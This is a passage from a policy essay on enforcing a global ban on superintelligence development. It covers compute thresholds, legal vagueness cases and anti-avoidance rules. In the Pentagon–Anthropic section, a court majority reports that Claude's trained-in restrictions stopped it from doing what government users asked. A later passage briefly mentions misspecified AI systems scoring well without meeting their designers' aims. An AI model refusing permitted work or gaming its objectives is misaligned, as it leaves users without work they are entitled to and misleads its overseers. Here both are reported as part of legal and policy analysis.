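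The argument for numerical limits is sound, but it applies to only part of the draft. Few developers would openly plan a run above 10^24 FLOP. Most everyday disputes would probably be about refused approvals, paused runs and restricted research, which cannot be resolved by applying the numerical limits.

### How quickly a compute limit goes out of date

A fixed compute limit loosens as algorithms and data improve. At an improvement rate of *r* times a year, a limit of *C* after *t* years allows as much as

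C × r^t

would allow today. If algorithms improve threefold a year, 10^24 FLOP will do the work of 2.7 × 10^25 after three years, because 3 × 3 × 3 is 27. That is more than the EU's limit today. To keep the permitted level of ability constant, the enforcer would have to reduce the limit to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The 16 unmonitored H100s could reach this in 27 days.

The threefold figure comes from research published in 2024, and MIRI noted that more recent data pointed to a much faster rate. The table compares the threefold rate with a tenfold rate and with the sixtyfold rate at the top of Barnett's range.

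| Improvement per year | What 10^24 FLOP would be worth after one year | What it would be worth after three years | Limit needed after three years to allow no more than today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 10 times | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^21 |
| 60 times | 6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 4.6 × 10^18 |

At the highest rate, a single H100 could reach the reduced limit in little more than an hour, and no inspector could enforce that limit. This rate may not last for three years or apply equally to models of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past improvement came from methods that help large models most, and that small models had improved far more slowly than researchers had assumed. If that continues, a low limit would last longer than the table suggests.

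The ban on research into better algorithms is meant to slow the decline. Scher and colleagues regard it as unavoidable, because developers could still make progress through algorithms if only compute were restricted. The effectiveness of the exact limit therefore depends on the vaguest part of the agreement. If the research restrictions failed, the limit would prevent less each year, even though it would still be exact.

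The draft also lets the technical body test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, to see how capable a model trained with a given amount of compute can now be. The body could then propose a lower limit. The United States and China would each have a veto, so either could keep an outdated limit in place once the emergency period ended.

Limits that trigger duties may need to rise over time. The compute used for the largest models has doubled roughly every six months, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's limit to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. Raising it makes sense if the purpose is to single out the few most advanced models at any time. But a limit meant to stop models from reaching a particular level of danger has to fall as algorithms improve. An enforcer that copied the EU's number and its revisions would gradually loosen this limit when it should be tightening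 it.

### Models just below a limit

There is no public evidence that a developer has trained a model just under 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP to avoid a legal duty. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, roughly half the EU's limit of 10^25, but their developers could easily have used that amount to save money.

The lack of evidence of gaming is only slightly reassuring. The duties are recent, and complying with them costs little compared with developing a leading model. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it, rarely precisely enough to distinguish 9.9 × 10^24 from 1.1 × 10^25. Nobody has yet had to work under a ban. The chips that Nvidia designed to fit American export limits are a better guide to what companies do when exceeding a limit would shut them out of a whole market.

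Dean Ball, an American policy analyst and former White House adviser, objects that companies try to cut their compute costs whatever the law requires, so a model may fall below the limit simply because its developer was saving money. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than the earlier, less capable GPT-4.5, because it had found better returns in the later stages of training.

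This weakens the case for treating every model below the limit as a sign of bad faith, but it makes the limit look less reliable. If a dangerous model takes only 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train, the limit would not stop it, whether its developer was evading the law or saving money. But companies have generally spent their savings on larger training runs, which a ban would prevent. A ban could therefore slow the most advanced developers for some time, even if it did not stop smaller models from gradually improving.

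### Limits on companies or capabilities

Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025). They argue that experts still disagree about how to identify and measure the risks of advanced AI, so the main task for now is to help governments and the public understand those risks. In their view, rules for large frontier developers would do this better than rules for particular models or uses. A company's total spending on AI research could determine whether the rules applied to it.

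This would prevent some of the gaming that worries supporters of compute limits, because a large developer could not escape its duties by making one model slightly smaller. It also covers problems that a count of operations misses, such as poor security or dangerous experiments inside the company. A voluntary accord between the White House and six AI companies in September 2026 also works at the company level. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

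A company test is less suitable for a prohibition. A government can require a large company to disclose its safety practices, but it would make little sense to ban the company from existing. The enforcer would still have to define what the company may not do, using either a number or a vague description. The test would also miss a small laboratory that found an inexpensive way to build a dangerous model, and it would work poorly for government projects, which have no revenue and may have secret budgets. In a global agreement, the test may be best used to decide who must admit inspectors, while the prohibition itself applies to everyone.

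Limiting a model's capabilities is the most direct alternative, because capabilities are more closely tied to the danger than compute or company size. MIRI would prefer this in principle, but capabilities can be tested only after training, when a dangerous model may already be impossible to contain. A developer could also cross a capability limit by accident, but it can estimate a run's compute before starting. Evaluators using existing tests may also fail to draw out everything a model can do.

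The seriousness of the delay depends on what the enforcer wants to prevent. A test before release can still stop a company from giving the public a model that helps people make weapons, unless someone steals the model first. But the test comes too late if the model is dangerous as soon as it exists. The pause orders in the draft by Scher and colleagues partly address this problem, because inspectors can obtain and test copies of a model during training. That works if dangerous abilities develop gradually enough for one test to detect them before they become uncontrollable by the next. If they appear suddenly, only a limit that applies before training could, of these measures, prevent the model from existing, and only if the limit was low enough.

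## Court and sanctions records on vague prohibitions

Most everyday disputes under the strictest draft treaty would depend on officials' judgment, so it matters how officials have used similar powers before. American police enforcing vagrancy laws, a UN committee listing people linked to terrorists, and the Pentagon blacklisting an AI company all had to decide whom a loosely worded law covered. Courts later reviewed the police's and the Pentagon's decisions directly, but they could review the UN committee's decisions only through the European law that put them into effect.

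### The rule-of-law argument

Many legal philosophers hold that people must be able to find out what the law requires, and that the law must bind officials too. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Lon Fuller described a king, Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways. For example, Rex keeps his rules secret, writes a code that nobody can understand, and decides cases without regard to what he has published. Fuller thought that a ruler who failed completely in any one of the eight would have no legal system. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek was more concerned with how people plan their lives, which they can do if they can foresee how the state will use force against them. Hayek believed that words such as "fair" and "reasonable" in statutes made this harder to foresee because they left each case to a judge or an official.

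Timothy Endicott replies in *Vagueness in Law* (2000) and later essays that every legal system needs vague words, and that precise ones can also be arbitrary. English law forbids abandoning a child in a way likely to cause unnecessary suffering. Parliament could instead have banned leaving any child under 12 alone for more than 30 minutes. That rule would convict a parent who left a sensible eleven-year-old alone for longer, and acquit someone who left a baby beside a busy road for 20 minutes. Fuller took a partly similar view, warning that false clarity can do more damage than honest vagueness.

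Jeremy Waldron argues in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* (2011) that a vague law can guide people well. For example, a driver told to keep to a reasonable speed has to consider the traffic, the weather and the road. In an earlier essay, *Torture and Positive Law* (2005), Waldron doubts that everyone deserves to know exactly where a limit lies. In his view, a taxpayer may fairly ask how little tax the law requires, but a husband has no such claim to know how hard he can push his wife before it counts as domestic violence.

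A laboratory trying to get as close as possible to building superintelligence would be more like the husband. But much research near any AI limit is ordinary and useful, and the people doing it are in the taxpayer's position. Waldron's argument also assumes that officials and the public understand the vague words in much the same way, but their understandings have often differed.

### American vagueness doctrine

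American courts can strike down a criminal law for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. The Supreme Court relied on both grounds in *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972) when it struck down the city's vagrancy ordinance, which covered "common night walkers", "habitual loafers" and people "wandering or strolling around from place to place without any lawful purpose or object".

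Jacksonville police had used the ordinance against eight people in five incidents. Four of them, two white women and two Black men, were driving to a nightclub together. Officers charged them with "prowling by auto" and said they had stopped near a used-car lot that burglars had broken into several times, though there was no sign of a break-in that night. The Court said unanimously that the ordinance made innocent conduct a crime and that police could easily use it against the poor, nonconformists and dissenters.

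*Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) concerned a California law that required anyone loitering or wandering the streets to show "credible and reliable" identification when an officer asked. Police stopped or arrested Edward Lawson, a Black man who liked to go for long walks, about 15 times in less than two years. He was prosecuted twice and convicted once. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it let each officer decide what was credible. The Court considered this lack of guidance for the police more important than the lack of notice to the public. Lawson's experience also shows that officials can harm someone without winning in court. Repeated inspections or pause orders could similarly ruin an AI project that no tribunal ever found unlawful.

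Judges can struggle with vague words too. A federal law set a minimum sentence of 15 years for illegally possessing a gun if the offender had three earlier convictions for violent felonies, which included any crime presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Samuel Johnson received this sentence partly because of a conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. The Supreme Court decided four cases between 2007 and 2011 about which crimes the phrase covered, but lower courts still disagreed. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck the phrase down as too vague. Kaplow says precedent can turn a standard into something close to a rule, but these four decisions had not done so.

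The Court objected to the phrase in *Johnson* because judges had to imagine a typical case of the earlier crime and guess how dangerous it would be. It accepted laws under which juries decide, as they often do, whether what a defendant actually did created a "substantial risk". A ban on activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence might be workable if inspectors applied it to a model they had tested. If they had to guess what a typical project of that kind would lead to, the ban would resemble the phrase in *Johnson*.

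Even the ban on unreasonable speed has failed in court. In the late 1990s, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars and required only that people drive in a "reasonable and prudent" manner. An officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 mph on a dry, clear day but could not say what speed would have been acceptable. In 1998 the Montana Supreme Court held that the law was too vague to enforce in this way, and the legislature set a 75 mph limit the following year.

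These cases are the failures, so they don't show how often vague laws work. American courts apply standards such as negligence and reckless driving every day without striking them down. They also tolerate more vagueness in laws that regulate business. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court reasoned that companies can be expected to consult the law before acting and can sometimes ask officials what it means. Leading AI developers could do both. But the Court also called for more precision when a law carries criminal penalties, as the American bill to ban superintelligence does.

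### The UN list of al-Qaeda associates

The Security Council's sanctions against al-Qaeda come closer than any national law to a global prohibition with a vague test. A committee of the Council's fifteen members keeps a list of people and organisations "associated with" the group. Every country must freeze their money and stop them crossing its borders. The Council did not define "associated with" until 2005, and even then the definition included "otherwise supporting" the group's activities. The committee decides by consensus, often relying on intelligence that only one government has seen in full.

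In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the European Union froze his European assets within days. Nobody gave him reasons, and he had no independent body to appeal to. He sued in the EU courts, and the first to hear the case held in 2005 that it could hardly review the freeze, because EU countries had to obey the Security Council.

The European Court of Justice reversed this in September 2008. It had no power over the UN list, but it annulled the EU regulation that put the list into effect, as far as it applied to Kadi, because he had never had a chance to answer the evidence. The court accepted that a first freeze has to come without warning, so that the money can't be moved, but held that the authorities must then give their reasons. The UN committee supplied a short summary of reasons, the EU froze Kadi's assets again, and he sued again. In 2013 the court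 found that one allegation was too vague to answer and that the EU had produced no evidence for the others. The UN committee had already removed him from the list in October 2012, eleven years after adding him.

After the 2008 judgment, European governments risked having to disobey either their own courts or the Council. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who gathers information about people who ask to leave the list, meets them and reports to the committee. Since 2011 the Ombudsperson has also made recommendations. A recommendation to remove a name takes effect after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the Council. Members never used either power successfully in the office's first decade.

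By around 2020, petitioners had won removal in roughly 60 of some 80 completed cases. When the committee reviewed the list itself between 2008 and 2010, it removed a much smaller share, 45 of 488 names. Neither figure is an error rate, because people with good cases are more likely to apply, and because the Ombudsperson considers whether someone belongs on the list now. A person who has cut all ties with al-Qaeda can therefore succeed even if the original listing was right. But when an outsider reviewed the information name by name, a large share of the challenged listings did not have enough information to support them.

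The vague wording was only part of Kadi's problem, because he could not have disputed a secret accusation even under a test as exact as "sent more than $10,000 to an al-Qaeda account". An AI developer told only that it had exceeded 10^24 FLOP, without seeing the inspectors' calculation, would be in much the same position. Exact wording does help once the accuser has to give details, because the accused can then produce a bank statement or a training log.

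### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received this designation before.

The dispute began over the terms on which American defence agencies used Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Those terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the defence department wanted them to allow "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude as essential to national security. Anthropic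 refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

The department relied on two statutes with similar but not identical tests. The first, from 2011, concerns attempts by "an adversary" to sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system, for example by maliciously adding unwanted functions. The second, from 2018, refers to "any person" and ends its list of acts with "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the government on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

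| Question | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does openly insisting on contract terms count? | No, the law is aimed at covert acts | It can, whatever the company's motive |
| Was notice after the decision enough? | No, the government showed no urgency | Yes, because it was prompt and Anthropic could respond |
| Why did the government act? | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential term |

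In support of the government, the majority noted that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that one of the judges in the majority called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. On this view, a military that cannot inspect a model's reasoning has to be able to trust the model's maker, and officials are better placed than judges to decide whether the military can.

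The majority also concluded that the department acted because of the contract, not in retaliation for Anthropic's opinions. An extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows that the judges relied on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on military AI for years, yet the department still included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025 and acted only when the negotiations failed.

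Lin read the events differently. The government relied entirely on a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the result. The department's negotiator wrote it, although department regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. The negotiator warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot reach or change a model once the department has installed it, and the government stopped defending the claim. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the negotiator emailed Anthropic that "we are very close here" on a new contract. Lin agreed that the department could choose its own suppliers, but found no evidence that it had considered simply buying from someone else.

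Some of the conflict comes from the statutes. A court could consistently decide that an openly stubborn supplier is not an "adversary" but may still "manipulate" a system. But even the appeals court judges disagreed about what the same wording meant. CCIA, a trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. What counted was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read the same list of verbs and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress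 had described the threats it had in mind.

Anthropic could not easily have predicted this. Before March 2026, the department had approved Claude for classified work after an 18-month security review, and the contract already contained the disputed restrictions. Both statutes at that time dealt with sabotage and hidden code and did not mention terms of service.

Other companies also had to guess how far the ban extended. Law firms told clients that they might do best to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, which is the overcompliance that the economic models predict when a vague limit carries a severe penalty. Government lawyers retreated only when the ban was challenged in court. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists their assurances that military contractors could still use Claude for other customers' work. They also conceded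 that Hegseth had no legal authority to forbid all business with the company.

Either ruling could still be overturned. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal against Lin's decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). Morse expects it to agree because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the government since 2018. In the meantime, the designation under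 the 2018 law stands.

The case is an imperfect parallel because a government choosing its suppliers is entitled to more freedom than an enforcer deciding what anyone may build. It is most useful for showing how far a definition can stretch. Officials took a law Congress wrote with saboteurs in mind and applied it to a company that had openly refused a contract term, and two of the three appeals judges agreed that the words allowed it. A ban on activities that "materially advance toward superintelligence" has fewer limits in its wording than either statute.

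### Exact rules that everyone breaks

Exact rules can give officials arbitrary power too, if enough people break them. Robert Jackson, then the US attorney general, warned federal prosecutors in 1940 that with so many crimes on the statute books, they could find at least a technical violation by almost anyone. A prosecutor could therefore choose the person first and look for the offence afterwards. The law against splitting cash deposits to avoid a bank report has raised similar complaints.

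The 55 mph speed limit on the New Jersey Turnpike was exact, but it let the police stop practically anyone they liked. In *State v. Soto* (1996), Black drivers accused the state police of singling them out. Fred Last, of the public defender's office, drove the road at a steady 60 mph and found that about 98 per cent of the other cars were speeding. About 13.5 per cent of cars had a Black driver or passenger, but such cars made up about 36 per cent of the stops for which the police had recorded race. The judge found that the police had discriminated, and threw out the evidence from the stops.

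The exact speed limit did not stop the police from choosing whom to pursue, but it helped the drivers prove what had happened. Because anyone could tell who was speeding, the defence could count the offenders and compare them with the people the police had stopped. Under a ban on "unreasonable" driving, the police could have replied that the Black drivers had been driving less reasonably, and a survey could not easily have refuted that.

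How much power an exact rule gives officials depends on how many people break it. If 98 laboratories out of 100 are in breach, an enforcer can punish whichever it dislikes, but if only two are, it has little choice. Very few organisations could afford a training run far above a high compute limit, so a ban on such runs would leave little room for selective punishment. The minor duties around the ban are more worrying, because thousands of universities and companies might break the draft treaty's 16-H100 limit on unmonitored clusters, or miscount their operations. An enforcer that wanted to stop a particular laboratory would probably find a breach. The risk would grow each time officials lowered the limits to keep up with better algorithms, because the rules would then cover more projects.

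Selective enforcement is also hard to prove when there are only a few suspects. The New Jersey drivers had thousands of cars to compare. A Chinese laboratory that believed the enforcer was ignoring breaches at an American one would need to know what inspectors had found there. The enforcer could make that comparison possible by publishing every breach it found, including those it decided not to punish, but governments might resist because the findings could reveal military work.

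### Safeguards without a higher court

Some of the protections in these records depend on a court with authority over the lawmaker. Jacksonville had to stop using its ordinance because the Supreme Court could strike it down. No court had that power over the Security Council. Kadi won because the sanctions applied to his money only through an EU regulation, which an EU court could annul.

A global AI enforcer would often depend on national laws in the same way. If it ordered a company to stop training, a government would usually have to issue the order and cut off the chips or electricity, and the company could challenge that government in its own courts. This would protect American and European laboratories better than those in many other countries, where judges are unwilling to rule against the state. A government that wanted to shelter its own industry could also use its courts as an excuse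 for not enforcing the order. Court review would not help if another state responded to an alleged breach with a cyberattack or an airstrike, because there would be no domestic order to annul.

Other safeguards can exist inside the enforcer. Although the Ombudsperson is not a court, the office has given hundreds of pages of secret allegations a second review and taken dozens of names off the list. An AI enforcer could likewise have to state its reasons, show the accused the evidence and let an independent reviewer recommend that it drop the case. The rule for overriding the reviewer matters most. A recommended removal from the al-Qaeda list takes effect unless every committee member objects or one takes the case to the Council, so a single hostile government cannot quietly keep a name on the list. By contrast, the United States and China could each use their vetoes under the draft AI treaty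 to protect their own laboratories.

An enforcer might not create such a reviewer without pressure from a court. The Council had begun to reform the list before the 2008 judgment, partly because several European governments had complained, but those changes gave listed people only an office that forwarded their requests. The Council created the Ombudsperson fifteen months after the judgment. The reviewer also depends on governments to share what they know. Lin could examine the Pentagon's memorandum because the government had to file its record in court, whereas the Ombudsperson has to ask for classified information and can be refused. The office stood empty for almost a year in 2017–18, and the Council never extended it to its other sanctions lists.

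Courts are often slow, and delay matters more for AI than for a frozen bank account. Kadi waited nearly seven years for his first victory, but Judge Lin issued a temporary order for Anthropic on 26 March, seventeen days after the company sued. The D.C. Circuit refused a similar request two weeks later. That court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" against the needs of a military at war, in a passage quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

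Judges would probably give an AI enforcer similar latitude in an emergency, and reasonably so, because a company can recover from a wrongful pause but nobody can recall a dangerous model that has spread. The European court's approach to asset freezes would suit this problem. An enforcer could stop a training run without warning, but it would have to give its reasons within days, and the pause would lapse unless an independent reviewer confirmed it. The reviewer could check the enforcer's count against an exact limit, but under a vague one would also have to decide what the law meant, while facing the same pressure from powerful governments as the enforcer.

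## Exact limits backed by anti-avoidance clauses

An enforcer can publish an exact limit and add an *anti-avoidance clause*, which forbids structuring activities to get around it. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, a laboratory that split a run of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP into three runs of 5 × 10^23 to stay under it would break the clause, even though each run obeyed the limit. The clause is a standard, because somebody has to decide afterwards why the laboratory split the work. American banking law and British tax law both contain such clauses, and officials have used them very differently.

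### Splitting cash deposits

Since the early 1970s, American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, which uses the reports to look for money laundering and tax evasion. Customers could avoid a report by making several smaller deposits. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to *structure* transactions, which means splitting a large one to evade the report.

The Supreme Court considered the new crime in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf had lost $160,000 at a Reno casino and returned a week later to pay $100,000 of it in cash. An official told him that the casino would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but not a cashier's cheque. Banks also had to report large cash transactions, so Ratzlaf bought several cheques, each for less than $10,000 and from a different bank. Prosecutors did not claim that the money came from crime.

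A jury convicted Ratzlaf, but the Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The law punished people who broke it "willfully", so the majority held that prosecutors had to prove he knew that structuring was illegal. People may split deposits for ordinary reasons, such as a fear that burglars will learn about the cash. The majority also cited an 1862 tax on cheques of $20 or more, which a debtor could lawfully avoid by writing two cheques for $10.

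Congress responded by removing the word "willfully" from the offence, which closed the gap Ratzlaf had used. Prosecutors now have to show only that someone split transactions, knew that banks must report large ones, and meant to prevent the report. They do not have to prove any link to drugs, fraud or unpaid tax, so the offence also covers a shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 of honest earnings twice a week to avoid a report that might prompt an audit.

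The Internal Revenue Service could seize money it believed someone had structured without charging the owner with a crime. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of these seizures from 2012 to 2014 in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). Of the 278 investigations in which the auditors could tell where the money came from, 252, or 91 per cent, involved lawful money. Investigators established tax violations in 21 of these. In the other 231, the government had no evidence of any offence except structuring, and it kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 each.

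Agents relied mainly on patterns in bank records and usually interviewed the owners only after taking the money. In 141 of 229 interviews, the owner knew about the report and admitted staying below $10,000 on purpose, so the agents had often correctly identified the offence as Congress defined it. In 54 interviews, the owner gave an explanation that the auditors considered reasonable, such as a restriction in an insurance policy. In 43 of those, the auditors found no evidence that the agents had considered it.

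Similar conduct led to very different results. One car dealership denied structuring and lost all of the roughly $262,000 agents had seized. In another case from the same field office, the government returned $450,000 of the $500,000 it had taken from a gun dealer, despite evidence that the dealer had split $940,000 of deposits to avoid an audit. Only one owner in the sample fought the seizure to a judgment, and she won because the government had filed too late. State and local agencies that joined an investigation could receive up to 80 per cent of the proceeds, which gave them a reason to prefer easy cases.

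In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would normally stop seizing money from legal sources in structuring cases. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in fiscal year 2015, although the law had not changed. According to the Institute for Justice (2019), which campaigned against the seizures, two owners who were never charged spent years in legal proceedings to recover their money. Congress made the restriction permanent in 2019. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, the IRS may now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime. If an owner asks for a hearing, a court must normally decide within 30 days. Splitting lawful deposits to avoid the report is still a crime.

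Congress originally aimed the clause at evading the reports, not at the crimes the reports were meant to uncover. An AI clause against "evading the compute limit" would have the same fault unless it also required the enforcer to show that the project had produced, or would produce, something the limit was meant to prevent.

Adding up the parts can catch some splitting. Banks have to add up a customer's cash transactions on the same day, and in 37 per cent of the files TIGTA examined, a bank had filed at least one report despite the split. An enforcer could count successive training runs on one model as a single run, much as the American rule on linked data centres adds up their chips. It would then need the vaguer anti-avoidance clause only for arrangements that the counting rules missed.

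### The British test for clear abuse

The United Kingdom's general anti-abuse rule took effect in July 2013, according to *Dirty dozen*, an article from the Scottish accountants' body ICAS. The rule applies to arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", as quoted in *More GAAR advisory panel opinions in HMRC's favour*. Lawyers call this the *double reasonableness* test. A judge who thinks a tax scheme is unreasonable must still let it stand if a reasonable person could defend it.

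A taxpayer who loses has to pay the avoided tax and may owe a penalty of up to 60 per cent of it, so someone who avoided £100,000 could pay £160,000. Because the penalty rises with the tax at stake, a small misjudgment costs little. A severe fixed penalty, by contrast, can frighten people away from useful activity when the limit is uncertain.

The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), must consult an advisory panel before it finally cancels a tax advantage under the rule, but the panel's opinions are not binding. Tax Research UK's *The new General Anti-Abuse Rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) objected that panel members from tax firms and large companies would tolerate more avoidance than the public does. Taxpayers might instead worry that the panel favours HMRC, because HMRC's commissioners appoint its members, according to HMRC's *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory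 Panel*.

The panel's first four opinions all favoured HMRC. One of them, HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 10 November 2017*, found that a company's use of gold bullion to reward employees was not a reasonable course of action under the tax rules concerned. By June 2022 there were 19 published opinions, at least 80 per cent of them about contrived ways of paying employees, according to Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022). The panel has not always found abuse, and HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 26 April 2022*, on the repayment of a loan through a group of companies, is meant to help people recognise when an arrangement may be acceptable.

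HMRC has therefore used the rule sparingly, mostly against similar, blatant schemes. Its record on arbitrary enforcement is much better than that of the American seizures. It is harder to tell whether the rule has reduced avoidance, because it is meant mainly as a deterrent and schemes that nobody tried leave no records. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of other powers against avoidance that the government gained at about the same time, including one in 2014 to demand disputed tax before a court had ruled.

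A narrow test lets some borderline schemes succeed. This is tolerable in tax because Parliament can change the law the next year and the country loses only money. An AI enforcer could apply the double test before punishing anyone, but let inspectors pause a project on weaker grounds.

### Safety margins and notification bands

An enforcer can reduce the danger from developers who train models just below the limit by setting the limit well below the point where it expects serious harm. If it believed that danger began at 10^25 FLOP, it could set the limit at 10^24, and a developer that stopped at 9.9 × 10^23 would still have used only about a tenth of the compute it considered dangerous.

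The margin shrinks as algorithms improve. At a threefold improvement each year, a tenfold margin lasts a little over two years, and at a sixtyfold improvement it lasts less than seven months. Splitting can use it up immediately. If a developer could combine eleven runs of 9.5 × 10^23 into one model, the total would exceed 10^25. A margin therefore needs counting rules. It also forbids much harmless work, and developers who know that the danger point is supposed to be ten times higher will press for a higher limit.

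A *notification band* is a range below the prohibited level where activity is allowed but must be reported. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, for example, developers might have to report every run above 10^23. Inspectors could then see who was working near the limit and ask why. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes a comparable recent rule in the United States. Certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico that handle money transfers and similar services have to report cash transactions from $1,000 through $10,000.

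A customer can still split a payment into amounts of $950, so a band moves the gaming to its lower edge. Gaming does less harm there because the customer needs more than ten times as many transactions to handle the same sum. A wide band also produces many reports of ordinary activity, which officials have to find time to read.

People may dispute whether a reporting duty applies to them. Tax Policy Associates' *Property118's tribunal win* (2026) describes a firm that sold a complex tax scheme to British landlords. HMRC decided that the firm should have disclosed the scheme, but a tribunal disagreed in 2026. The tribunal did not rule on whether the scheme saves tax, yet the firm was soon using the decision to sell it again. A band defined by a number of operations would be easier to apply than a duty to report "avoidance schemes", although a developer could still miscount or fail to report.

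### Limits that outlive their purpose

The $10,000 threshold for cash reports has not risen with prices, and $10,000 in the early 1970s would be worth more than $70,000 now. In a June 2026 letter, members of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) called the filing thresholds outdated. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering raising them. A Senate bill would raise the cash-report threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025).

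A measurable proxy can also lose all connection with the danger. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, borrows a term from AI research, where a *misspecified* system may earn a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The article's closest precedent for a compute limit is the US control on supercomputer exports. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers became faster, it repeatedly raised the threshold, which reached 85 billion by the end of 2000, about 436 times the original. By then buyers could link many unrestricted computers into a cluster more powerful than most supercomputers, so no threshold for single machines could work, but the government kept using the measure until 2006.

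The same article describes a 1992 American law that required makers of digital music recorders to pay royalties. Congress expected people to record on digital tape, and the law's definitions left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. In 1999 a court held that an early MP3 player was exempt because it copied its music from a computer. The judges accepted that their reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act" but followed the wording.

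To prevent such failures, the article recommends avoiding proxies where possible, reviewing them often and updating them quickly. It also recommends a *purpose clause*, which states in the law what the proxy is for, so that judges can interpret unclear wording in light of that purpose. There is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work, and officials often treat compulsory reviews as a formality. An enforcer could also apply a purpose clause too broadly. If it could ban any project below 10^24 FLOP for conflicting with the treaty's purpose, staying below that limit would no longer protect anyone from a ban.

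Instead of relying on reviews, the treaty could lower its compute limit automatically, for example by dividing it by three every January unless the members agreed otherwise. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States or China can keep an outdated limit by vetoing a lower one. With an automatic reduction, a state that wanted to keep the old limit would have to persuade the others.

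The schedule would still depend on a forecast of algorithmic progress. If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year while the limit fell only threefold, then after three years developers could stay within the limit and build models that would have needed 37 times the original limit when the schedule began. Developers would also have a reason to rush their largest projects before the limit fell each January.

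### Advance rulings and precedent

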